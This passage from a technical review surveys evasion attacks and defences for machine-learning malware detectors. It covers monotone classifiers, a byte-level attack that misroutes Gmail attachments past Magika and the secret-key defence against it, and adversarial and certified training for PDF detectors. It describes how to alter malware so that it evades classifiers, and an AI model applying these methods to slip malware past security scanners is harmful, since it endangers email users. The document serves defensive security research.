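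Skylight at first limited the risk by withholding the name of the game and the list of strings, and it gave Cylance the technical details after publication. In its September update, Skylight released the name and the list, and also reported that the home edition was still vulnerable. That decision is harder to defend, because it gave attackers a working method against a product whose users had no fix.

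### Models that additions cannot fool

A detector can resist additive attacks if its features and its scoring rule satisfy certain conditions. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed using a *monotone* classifier, in which raising a feature can never lower the malicious score. If x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x, the rule f is monotone when

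$$x\le x'\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x)\le f(x')$$

P is a malicious file that the detector blocks, and P′ is the same file with extra content. The feature mapping is φ, and the threshold is τ.

1. Adding content lowers no feature, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
2. The rule is monotone, so f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).
3. The detector blocks P, so τ ≤ f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), and it also blocks P′.

This holds however much the attacker adds, even if they know every parameter of the model. But if the attacker removes or rewrites content, for example with a search that changes individual bytes, a feature's value may fall, which can lower the score.

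The first step also fails if the features measure proportions. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of byte histograms, which record how common each byte value is. If 10 of a file's 100 bytes have a suspicious value, adding 100 bytes with other values lowers the suspicious share from 10% to 5%, even though the count stays at 10.

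Incer and colleagues went through the features of an earlier malware detector and kept only those whose values an attacker couldn't easily lower. An attacker can easily import an extra library function, for instance, but removing one that the malware uses may break it. They replaced the separate features for each packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) with a single feature for the use of any packer, because attackers can easily switch packers. They dropped network addresses, which attackers can change at will.

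A monotone detector can still use evidence of harmlessness if attackers can't forge it. Incer and colleagues created a feature for each trusted software publisher, which is 1 if the publisher has *not* signed the program, so removing a signature only raises the score. This works only if attackers can't obtain a trusted publisher's signature.

The monotone models in Microsoft's Defender antivirus are stricter and ignore signatures altogether. Microsoft notes that criminals have obtained trusted certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses, and that the LockerGoga ransomware carried a valid signature. Incer and colleagues' short list of trusted publishers would exclude most such certificates, but it would not exclude a certificate stolen from a listed publisher.

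Restricting a neural network's weights to non-negative values doesn't always make it monotone. Fleshman and colleagues, in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), applied this restriction to MalConv, a malware detector that reads raw bytes. Later researchers still evaded it by appending content. *Mal2GCN* (2021) attributes this to the embedding layer, which converts each byte into a list of learned numbers. Even when that layer's weights are non-negative, the network isn't monotone. Herzog and colleagues found a similar problem when they constrained only the last layer of an Android detector. Their strongest attack still evaded the detector every time, because added features could lower the values that reached the last layer.

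### The cost in detection

The toy detector becomes monotone if it ignores c and computes 3a + 2b. Adding harmless content then can't lower a file's score. But a harmless file with b = 1 and c = 2, which used to score 0, now scores 2, and the detector blocks it. Raising the threshold to 3 fixes that false positive but lets through malware with only b = 1, which the original detector would have caught.

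Incer and colleagues measured how much less malware a monotone classifier detects than an ordinary one, using 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They trained on older scans and tested on the next ones, repeating this for five dates. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the ordinary classifier detected 74.6% of malware on average and the monotone one 61.9%. Part of the gap arose because the monotone classifier used only about half of the 200,000 features, while the ordinary one used all of them.

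They then combined the two classifiers and blocked a file if either flagged it. In one combination, the monotone classifier detected 56% of malware and the ordinary one added another 17%, for a total of 73% with about 1% false positives. An additive attack could hide only the extra 17%. Without attacks, the combination was nearly as good as the ordinary classifier alone.

Microsoft similarly runs monotone models alongside ordinary ones, which detect more malware overall. It added the first monotone models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018. Microsoft reports that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that no other model catches. It also says these models are key to preventing attacks like Skylight's, but it reports no test of the game strings against Defender.

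Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the cost with an Android detector called MalSets. A neural network turns each feature string s of an app into a list of numbers, φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on. MalSets keeps the largest value in each position and adds these up with non-negative weights:

$$r_j=\max_{s}\varphi_j(s),\qquad f=b+\sum_j w_j r_j,\quad w_j\ge 0$$

Suppose a malicious string has the value 5 in one position and each harmless string has −1. In a sum, five harmless strings cancel the malicious one, but the maximum stays at 5 however many harmless strings the attacker adds. MalSets also accepts strings that were not in its training data, which most earlier detectors of this kind ignore.

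The researchers trained the detectors on Google Play apps from 2021, updated them every month and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They simulated five kinds of attack, each adding up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None of the attacks evaded MalSets or the older monotone models. The strongest attack evaded all but one of the ordinary published detectors at least 95% of the time.

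The table shows performance without attacks. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with the share of malware detected, and 100 is a perfect score.

| Type of detector | F1 of ordinary version | F1 of monotone version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
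| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

MalSets loses the smallest share, but only slightly less than the linear model. Its larger advantage is a much better ordinary detector to start from, so its monotone version still outperforms ten of the twelve published detectors in the comparison. These losses aren't directly comparable with the 13 percentage points that Incer and colleagues reported, because the two studies used different data and measures.

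The monotone version's benefit under attack also depends on how the defender retrains. In one test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and analysts labelled some of them for the monthly updates. Retraining on these apps brought the ordinary version of MalSets back to an F1 of 36.7, slightly below the monotone version's 38.4. When the attacker altered the apps further so that analysts were less likely to select them for labelling, the ordinary version reached only 30.3.

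### Attacks that monotone models do not stop

Herzog and colleagues leave open how well MalSets would resist an attacker who removes malicious features without breaking the malware. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) suggests that this is a real limitation. In its experiments, monotone models resisted insertions best, but models trained to withstand both insertions and deletions did better against unrestricted attacks.

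Gimenez and colleagues offer a partial defence against attackers who rewrite code. If an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their total stays the same, so a monotone detector that uses the total isn't affected. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks, so its guarantee covers only the kinds of change in those examples. They also prove that any detector that is robust against a given set of changes can be expressed as a monotone detector on suitable features. The proof constructs those features from the robust detector's own scores, so designers can't use it to find them unless they already have a robust detector.

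With a monotone model, an attacker can also get a legitimate program blocked by adding suspicious content to it, because no amount of harmless content in the program will lower its score again. Incer and colleagues considered this less likely because attackers have less reason to do it. Herzog and colleagues warn of a related poisoning attack, in which someone adds malicious features to harmless training samples so that the detector learns to give those features less weight.

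## Misdirecting malware in Gmail by changing a few bytes (2025)

Skylight had to change the score that Cylance's scanner gave a malicious file. With large mail services, attackers may be able to avoid the most thorough scanners instead, because these check only the files that an earlier model sends them. Gmail's attachment filter works this way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing a few bytes could make this earlier model mistake a file's type and send the file to a scanner built for a different type.

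The earlier model is called Magika, and seven of the study's ten authors helped build it. They worked with Google engineers on a fix, so the study covers six possible defences as well as the attack.

### The model that chooses the scanner

Gmail checks attachments in three stages. A fast check looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds nothing, one or more file-type detectors, including Magika, identify the file's type. The file then goes to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. These scanners take too much computing power to run on every file (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, *Magika*, 2024). Magika needs about 6 milliseconds per file on an ordinary processor. In 2024, Gmail and Google Drive used it on hundreds of billions of files a week.

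Magika is a neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. It estimates how likely the file is to belong to each of 113 types. On a test set of 1.2 million files, it reached an average F1 score of 99%, 12 percentage points higher than the best older tool.

Most older tools look for handwritten patterns, and small changes can cause errors in them too. The standard Unix tool *file* recognised one snippet of JavaScript only after Fratantonio and colleagues removed the spaces around an equals sign.

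Magika was tested on ordinary files. When Fratantonio and colleagues collected training files from VirusTotal, they left out any that an antivirus engine had flagged, because malware is more likely to disguise its type. Magika therefore had little chance to learn from deliberately disguised files. Its developers never claimed it could withstand attacks, and they invited others to look for adversarial examples. Gmail added it to the existing detectors anyway, because it was more accurate on many important file types.

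An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious PDF sent to a scanner for Windows programs, which isn't designed to find malicious PDFs. The attacker may then be able to skip the laborious work of obscuring what the file does, which is usually needed to hide it from a PDF scanner.

### Searching for the right bytes

The attacker wants to change the file's apparent type by altering as few bytes as possible:

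$$\min_{x'}\;\#\{i:x'_i\neq x_i\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(x')\neq R(x),\quad x'_i=x_i\ \text{ for } i\notin B$$

Here x is the original file, x′ is the altered one, R is the type Magika assigns, and B is the set of positions the attacker may change. The first expression counts the changed bytes.

Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical. Each byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are about 390,000 ways to change one of the 1,536 bytes and about 77 billion ways to change two. Nasr and colleagues therefore adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for attacking language models. The original method searches for text to add to the end of a user's request. The adapted version changes bytes that are already in the file:

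1. Compute the gradient for every byte that Magika reads, and pick the positions where it is largest.
2. Try different values at those positions and run the model on each altered file.
3. Keep the single change that brings the model closest to a wrong answer, then start again from the new file.

The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a byte may jump from 3 to 200. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to choose which changes to try, and has to run the model to see what each one does.

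In this made-up example, a router gives a file a margin, which is the file's score for "PDF" minus its score for the next most likely type. The router treats the file as a PDF if the margin is above zero. The table shows the lowest margin the attacker can reach by changing each of three bytes.

| Round | Margin before the change | Changing byte A | Changing byte B | Changing byte C | Change kept |
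|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 | B |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | A |

After two rounds, the router no longer classifies the file as a PDF. The effect of one byte can depend on the others, so the attacker recomputes the gradient after each change. Byte A, for example, lowered the margin by 2 in the first round and by 3 in the second. The search can still miss two bytes that have little effect separately but a large effect together, so a better search might need fewer changes than the study reports.

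Nasr and colleagues first ran the attack on 1,130 files, ten of each type, without checking whether the altered files still worked. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of them, and over half needed fewer than three. Magika reads only a small part of each file, so five bytes is about 0.3% of its input, even when the file is several megabytes. As a share of the input, the changes are about as large as those in attacks on other kinds of model. Reading so little makes Magika fast, but it also lets an attacker ignore the rest of the file.

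This was a white-box attack, which would be unrealistic against many commercial products. But Google had published Magika with its parameters, and Gmail used the same ones. Nasr and colleagues confirmed this by sending several files through Gmail and finding that its model behaved like the public version.

### Keeping the file usable

A real attacker needs the altered file to open and do its damage. The operating system must recognise the file's type, often from a few fixed bytes at the start, and the program that opens the file must find a valid structure inside. Nasr and colleagues therefore restricted the search to *blind spots*, bytes that can change without affecting how the file works, such as those in a comment.

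They found blind spots with Mitra, a tool that handles 40 file formats. In some archive formats, an attacker can typically change all of the first 2,048 bytes. Most other common formats allow comments or extra metadata, and usually leave at least 2,000 of those bytes free to change after some rearranging. A few have only scattered gaps, such as obsolete fields. Magika reads only the first 512 of these bytes, but that is usually enough room for an attack that changes about a dozen bytes.

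The restricted attack eventually succeeded on every file in seven common formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. Changing 13 bytes was enough for a 90% success rate in all seven, with Office files needing the most changes. The rise from 5 bytes to 13 only roughly measures how many more bytes the attack must change to keep the file intact, because the first experiment covered 113 file types.

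Nasr and colleagues designed the changes to preserve each file's behaviour, but the files in their Gmail demonstration are the only ones they confirmed still worked as malware. This is worth checking because the backdoor triggers of Severi and colleagues stopped about half of the malware from working. However, editing ignored bytes should do less damage to a program than changing its size or sections.

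### Sending a file through Gmail

The 90% success rate is for fooling Magika. Nasr and colleagues describe testing Gmail's whole filter by sending one malicious PDF, and they give no success rate for getting past it.

The researchers chose a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that Gmail's signature check would not stop it. They removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail seemed to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. Gmail also rejected files ending in ".exe". The researchers then altered the PDF so that both Magika and older file-type tools would misidentify it. Gmail delivered it to a second account that they controlled. They had permission from the Gmail team and sent no malware to anyone else.

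The missing extension makes the attack less useful. Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, still opened the file in its PDF viewer, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension. Nasr and colleagues accept that some people would be less likely to open such a file.

The choice of sample also makes it harder to tell how much the misrouting achieved. Nasr and colleagues state that the correct scanner would catch a malicious file if its bytes had not been altered. But this PDF had already escaped popular scanners, and one sample isn't enough to tell how often Gmail's specialised scanner would catch malware that those scanners miss.

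### Attacks built on substitute models

Gmail could prevent the white-box attack by using a private model with different parameters. An attacker would then need a transfer attack, developed against a substitute for Gmail's model.

Nasr and colleagues tested several private models against an attacker who knew Magika's design, how its developers had trained it and which defence Gmail was using, but not the private model's parameters or any secret settings. To train the substitutes, the researchers collected 20 million files from VirusTotal and the code-sharing site GitHub.

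The simplest defence is to train the same network again from a different random starting point. An attacker with one substitute then succeeded only 35% of the time after changing 10 bytes, while the same number of changes had fooled the public model almost every time. But the attacker can train several substitutes and search for changes that fool them all:

$$\min_{x'}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(x')$$

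N is the number of substitutes, and L_i(x′) falls as substitute i gets closer to misclassifying the altered file. A change that fools one network may work only because of how that network happened to be trained, but a change that fools many probably exploits something that Gmail's network has learned too. Adding even one substitute helped noticeably, and with enough of them the attack worked almost as well as attacking the private model directly.

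Gmail could also give its private model a different architecture, for example by changing the number or width of its layers. This made attacks from a single substitute less successful. The attacker can respond by training substitutes with many different architectures, and Nasr and colleagues found that using more substitutes, with more variety, made the attack more successful. They add that even this can't guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

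Another option is to change which bytes the model reads. A private Magika might start a few hundred bytes further into the file, or take more from the middle and less from the end. Some of the attacker's changes would then fall outside the bytes it reads, and others would appear in the wrong place. This made transfer much harder for an attacker with one substitute. But an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading a different selection of bytes, could raise the success rate above 90%.

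The attacker could make this easier by sending test files with their contents shifted by various amounts and seeing how the private model classified them. The results would narrow down which bytes the model reads. Researchers call this an *adaptive attack*, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

These three defences generally had little effect on the model's accuracy on ordinary files. But adversarial training, in which the model also learns from altered files with their correct labels, lowered that accuracy from 99% to 97% when the training files had up to 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% with 15. At 100 billion files a week, a drop of two percentage points would mean another 2 billion misidentified files a week, if the files resembled those in the test set.

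The protection was also narrow, because the attack succeeded almost every time once the attacker changed more bytes than had been changed in the training examples. Attackers could also use adversarial training on their own substitute models, so Nasr and colleagues did not pursue this defence further.

They then tried changing the public model so that it would be less useful as a substitute. The method, similarity unpairing, comes from earlier work by Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin. The defender continues training the public model to minimise

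$$\ell_{\text{type}}+\lambda\,\frac{g_{\text{pub}}\cdot g_{\text{priv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{pub}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{priv}}\rVert}$$

The first term is the penalty for getting file types wrong. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the public and private models. It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The number λ sets how much weight the defender gives to separating the gradients.

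The toy detector in the first section had the gradient (3, 2, −1). Suppose a private model has the gradient (1, −1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the cosine similarity is 0. A small step that lowers the toy detector's score as fast as possible would leave the private model's score unchanged.

The public version of Magika remained accurate after this treatment, and attacks built on it transferred less well. But an attacker who knew about the method could apply it repeatedly to the public model to create varied substitutes. As the number of substitutes grew, the number of bytes the attacker had to change for a 90% success rate fell sharply.

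### Scrambling the bytes with a secret key

In most of these experiments, attackers overcame the defence by training enough substitutes to cover the likely differences between the public and private models. Nasr and colleagues therefore looked for a change with far more possible variations than an attacker could try. They borrowed it from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method.

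AES scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. In a standard round, it replaces each byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four, and combines the result with a secret key. Full AES repeats this at least ten times, which removes any pattern a neural network could use. Gmail's private version of Magika uses only one round. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks, scrambles each with the same key, and passes the result to a network trained on files scrambled the same way.

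One round of scrambling leaves some patterns intact. If two files begin with the same 16 bytes, their first scrambled blocks are also identical, so the network can still learn what a typical PDF looks like. The attack becomes harder because changing one input byte in a standard round alters four output bytes. Without the key, the attacker can't work out exactly what the network will receive.

Stronger scrambling made the model less accurate. Accuracy fell significantly as the researchers added rounds. It also fell when they used a mode of AES that links each block to the previous one, so that a difference near the start of a file affects everything after it.

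To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained 512 substitutes with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. After changing 50 bytes, this attacker succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file. Google put the defence into Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues say the attacks in their paper no longer work there. They released the code for the defence but kept the attack code private.

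The 20% figure depends on the 50-byte limit, which a real attacker doesn't have to respect. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that counting bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. People may notice thousands of changed pixels in a picture, but hardly anyone reads the hidden comments in a PDF. Changing 1,000 bytes is no worse for the attacker than changing 10 if the malware still runs, and most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 changes near the start.

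The private model can also fail when an attacker changes many bytes at random, so some of the successes in the test with 512 substitutes may have been ordinary mistakes of this kind. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the public model now gives attackers little help than it is evidence that Gmail's version is hard to fool.

### Relying on a secret

An attacker who obtained the private model and its key could run the white-box attack again. Without them, an attacker could still query Gmail by sending altered files to their own account and seeing which ones arrive. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a large search of this kind can get past the defence, and that attacking the private model directly works better than relying on transfer from another model.

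Querying Gmail is harder than querying Magika because the sender learns whether a message got through but not which type Magika assigned to the attachment. If Gmail blocks the message, the sender may not know which check blocked it.

A defence that works only while its design is secret may stop working without warning, which the first section gave as a reason to distrust secrecy. Nasr and colleagues reply that many accepted security measures depend on keeping a small value secret. Operating systems, for example, load parts of a program at random memory addresses, so an attacker who finds a bug doesn't know where to direct the program. Compilers can also place a secret number, called a stack canary, next to important data in memory. If an attacker overwrites the data, the number usually changes too, and the program stops.

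The method is public in both examples, and the defender can choose a new secret if the old one leaks. Anyone can also read the code of Gmail's defence. But while a computer can pick new memory addresses every time a program starts, changing Magika's key requires training a new network, because the existing network was trained on bytes scrambled with the old key.

The connection with AES may also make the defence sound stronger than it is. Cryptographers trust AES with its full number of rounds, but a single round is easy to break for someone who can compare the original bytes with the scrambled ones. Gmail's users never see the scrambled bytes, so they can't recover the key this way, but the security of full AES still doesn't carry over to the defence. The evidence for the defence is the experiment with 512 substitutes, and a better transfer attack might do more damage.

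The secret key also protects only organisations that have one. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than one million downloads a month and support for over 200 file types. Newer versions have a somewhat different architecture from the one in the study, but their parameters are still public. An organisation that uses the public model to choose between malware scanners is therefore probably vulnerable to the white-box attack, unless it trains a private version with its own key.

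### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many practitioners doubt that criminals would go to this much trouble. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that attackers generally use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore had little reason to prioritise defences against adversarial examples. The paper grew out of a research seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry said that "real attackers guess".

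Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. In their study of phishing pages, described in the first section, the company's detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the image tricks the researchers found among the others had been known for decades.

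A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector gave similar evidence. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on what they knew about phishing. But the winners were the last to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Researchers who measure an attack by its number of queries therefore miss the time people spend on it. In a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, and that the optimisation is cheap by comparison.

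Apruzzese and colleagues also objected that researchers often attack a model in isolation. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, which mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know what got them caught, or even that a model was involved.

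Nasr and colleagues accept that criminals have rarely used gradients against working products. They cite the usual explanation, that an easier method is nearly always available. They argue that Gmail was an exception because fooling a small public model was easier than hiding malware from a specialised scanner. They add that the attacker could avoid using gradients by trying random byte changes and keeping the best. Such a search would probably need more attempts, but they don't report how many.

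*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders can't see the model's gradients, the systems aren't meant to answer outsiders' queries, and the features constrain one another, which limits the changes an attacker can make. Magika was much more exposed. Anyone could download the model Gmail was using and send an attachment to their own account, and most file formats left plenty of bytes free to change.

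The researchers have less evidence that the attack was the easiest one. Their demonstration needed a PDF that popular scanners already missed, and a way around the older file-type tools and the rules on extensions. They did not compare this effort with the effort of hiding the malware from Gmail's PDF scanner. Apruzzese and colleagues had found the same gap in other research. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

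*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises another doubt about academics' attacks on working products, since it may be unclear who would carry out the same attacks maliciously in real life. Criminals already send malware by email, so the motive is clear for Gmail. It is less certain that they would accept a file without an extension, since fewer recipients would be able or willing to open it.

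The lack of known incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators could easily miss a gradient-based attack. A changed byte in a PDF comment looks the same whether the attacker chose it with a gradient or by guessing. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may use gradients, but add that "we cannot prove it (yet)". They support research into recognising adversarial examples after an attack.

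They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. That is a good reason for Gmail to use its secret key even if no criminal had yet tried the attack. The key adds almost no overhead and stops outsiders from simply downloading the model they want to fool.

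## Training malware detectors on adversarial examples (PDF and Android experiments)

Nasr and colleagues gave up on adversarial training for Magika because it lowered accuracy on ordinary files and protected only against small changes. Researchers who work on malware detectors have tried the method much more thoroughly, first on PDF files and later on Android apps and Windows programs. Some of their detectors became much harder to evade, but often with more false positives or computing time.

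### One round of training

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest average penalty on the training files. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average penalty after an attacker has altered each file in the worst permitted way:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big]$$

Here x is a file's feature list, y is its correct label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and 𝔼 is the average over the training data D. N(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the designer wants the model to resist, often all those with at most ε changed features. The inner maximization is an evasion attack on the current model, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. The poisoning problem described earlier also had two levels, but the attacker controlled the outer one.

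In each round, the algorithm takes a small batch of files. It holds the model fixed and searches for the permitted change to each malicious file that most increases the model's error. It then adjusts the model to classify the altered files correctly. The next round needs a new attack because the adjusted model has different weaknesses.

The toy detector from the first section computes 3a + 2b − c and blocks files that score 2 or more. Suppose an attacker can add up to four units of c. The malicious file with a = b = 1 and c = 0 scores 5, so the inner attack adds all four units and lowers the score to 1. The outer step then raises the altered file's score by moving each weight in proportion to that feature's value. The altered file has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 4, so the weight of c moves four times as far as the others. With a step of 0.1, the weights become 3.1, 2.1 and −0.6. The altered file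 now scores 2.8, and the detector blocks it.

An attacker who adds eight units of c can still lower the score to 0.4, because the training did not include such a large change. The step also affects harmless files, raising the score of one with a = 1 and c = 2 from 1 to 1.9. A second identical step would raise it to 2.8 and create a false positive. Designers therefore keep unaltered files in each batch, so that training on the harmless ones counteracts these weight changes.

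Adversarial training is meant to make a detector resist the attacks used in training, as long as the real attacker stays within the permitted changes. This resistance also depends on how well the attack run during training searches for evasive versions of each file. If the search misses the version that is hardest to detect, the model may never learn to block it.

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, distinguish adversarial training from *adversarial retraining*, which adds a set of adversarial examples to the training data. Retraining is simpler, but examples made for the old model may not be the worst ones for the new model. Bostani and colleagues criticise much malware research for testing only retraining.

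### PDFs that evolved past two classifiers

The PDF experiments began with *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), which attacked two research classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate uses a random forest and looks at properties such as a document's metadata and the number and position of its objects. Hidost looks at the tree structure formed by a PDF's objects. Each of its 6,087 features records whether the file contains an object at a particular place in the tree.

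Hidost's designers meant it to resist evasion. In their test, what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack" raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. But Xu and colleagues noted that earlier studies had often allowed attackers only to insert content, because they assumed that deleting anything would break the malware.

Their own attack could also delete and replace objects. It needed the classifier's score for each file but no knowledge of how the classifier worked inside:

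1. Make a population of variants by randomly changing the object tree of a malicious PDF, using harmless PDFs as a source of new objects.
2. Get the classifier's score for each variant, and open each one in a sandbox to check that it still misbehaves.
3. Stop if a variant both misbehaves and passes the classifier.
4. Otherwise, replace the broken variants, keep the most promising ones, change them again and return to step 2.

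The search also reused sequences of changes that had worked well on other files. It succeeded with all 500 malicious PDFs against both classifiers. The sample left out files that the researchers' software couldn't unpack and reassemble without breaking them, so the attack may not work on every PDF. The attack also assumed that the classifier would answer many queries without adapting to them.

Xu and colleagues concluded that both classifiers relied on features that happened to distinguish malware from harmless files in the training data but weren't necessary for the malware to work. They also cautioned that even if a classifier resists a random search, a skilled attacker might still find changes that the search missed.

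An obvious response is to train the detector on the evasive files. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, by Yizheng Chen and colleagues, reports that when Xu's group did this in a follow-up, the false-positive rate rose to as much as 85%. Evasive PDFs resemble harmless ones, so a model that has to block every evasive variant can also block ordinary documents.

### Altered features and altered files

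Running every altered PDF in a sandbox takes too long to repeat throughout training. Designers usually alter the feature list instead, which is fast but may produce lists that match no working file. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong and colleagues asked whether training on these lists protects against real altered malware.

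Training on altered features was effective for content-based PDF detectors but had limited effect for structure-based ones. One possible reason is that a simple edit to a file can change many structural features. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, inserting pages can switch on up to 1,195 of 3,514 features. Training against changes to, say, 50 features does not cover that edit, even though it takes the attacker little effort.

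Both kinds of detector did significantly better when Tong and colleagues took account of *conserved features*, which are features that can't be changed individually without breaking the malware. For example, a PDF that attacks the reader software through JavaScript needs an object that holds the script. If the attack simulated during training isn't allowed to remove that object, the model can learn to rely on it.

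Training on altered features also protected against a wider variety of real attacks than tuning a classifier to resist one real attack. The later Android experiments showed a large difference of this kind.

Attacks on feature lists can also make a detector look weaker than it is. When Chen and colleagues let a gradient attack insert and delete features freely, their models caught 0.62% of the altered lists on average. They then turned the lists into real PDFs, and on average 94.25% of these failed as attacks, often because the changes had broken the malware.

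### Tested and certified robustness

Researchers can measure robustness by attacking a model and counting how many malicious files it still blocks. This gives *tested* robustness, and a better attack may lower the figure. *Certified* robustness is the share of files for which someone has proved that no permitted change can get the file past the model.

Chen and colleagues built a PDF classifier with certified robustness. They defined the permitted changes by the document's tree, which has up to 42 branches directly under its root in their data. The pages form one branch and the metadata another. The permitted changes included inserting anything within a single branch and deleting any part of a single branch. Larger changes they defined included deletions in two branches and insertions anywhere in the document.

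Even a single branch allows too many versions to check one at a time; the pages branch allows 2¹¹⁹⁵. Chen and colleagues therefore used interval analysis, which calculates a range that must contain every possible score. If c in the toy detector can be between 0 and 4, the malicious file scores between 1 and 5 before training. Part of that range is below the threshold of 2, so the file gets no certificate. After the training round described above, the range is 2.8 to 5.2, so no permitted amount of c can get the file past the detector.

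In a neural network, the analysis passes ranges of possible values from layer to layer. The final range may be wider than the scores the model can produce, so a file without a certificate may still be safe. To train the model, Chen and colleagues replaced the inner attack with the worst score in the final range. They gave the penalty based on that score the same weight as the ordinary penalty.

The PDF experiments used the same type of features as Hidost and a public collection of about 19,000 PDFs, roughly half of them malicious. The last three columns of the table give the share of malicious test files with a certificate for each kind of change.

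| Model | False positives | Training time | Deletion in one branch | Insertion in one branch | Insertion anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | Under 1 minute | 90.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, one-branch changes | 0.15% | 7 minutes | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone model, 100 trees | 1.78% | 1 minute | 7.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Certified training, one-branch changes | 0.56% | 84 minutes | 99.7% | 91.9% | 0% |
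| Certified training, also insertion anywhere | 1.89% | 84 minutes | 99.0% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

Against the adversarially trained network, a gradient attack that inserted content in one branch failed on 84.6% of the malicious files, but none of them had a certificate against such insertions. The attack was also an unreliable test, because it failed on more files (94.7%) when it could insert content anywhere. An attacker with that freedom can still make any one-branch insertion, so a thorough search would have failed on at most 84.6%.

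### What the certificate left open

Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that went beyond the permitted changes. They improved Xu and colleagues' evolutionary search and ran it on nearly 500 malicious PDFs. For every file, the search eventually evaded the ordinary network, the adversarially trained network and the network certified for one-branch changes.

Certified training made the attack harder. Getting every file past the ordinary network took up to 133 feature changes, compared with 252 for the adversarially trained network and 475 for the certified one. The search also needed up to 21 times as many edits to the PDFs. The easiest file for each network took 49, 39 and 159 changes respectively, so adversarial training made the easiest case slightly easier.

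These counts only roughly measure an attacker's effort, because a program makes the edits. Defeating each model took between three days and two weeks. That delay could hinder a criminal who needs a new file every hour, but probably not one who can wait for a single working document.

The last network in the table, which also had certificates for unlimited insertion, was harder to evade. It still detected 44% of the files after a three-week attack tailored to its defences. A comparable attack on the monotone model succeeded on every file with at most ten feature changes, by moving the malicious code to another part of the document and deleting what had revealed it.

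Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that the certificates did not cover. They inserted malicious code from each of 250 other files into a harmless PDF, one file at a time. The network certified for one-branch changes detected none of the resulting PDFs. Its certificates covered only edits to PDFs that were already malicious. The network certified for unlimited insertion detected 50.8%, and the monotone model detected 48.8%.

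### Why a few more false positives matter

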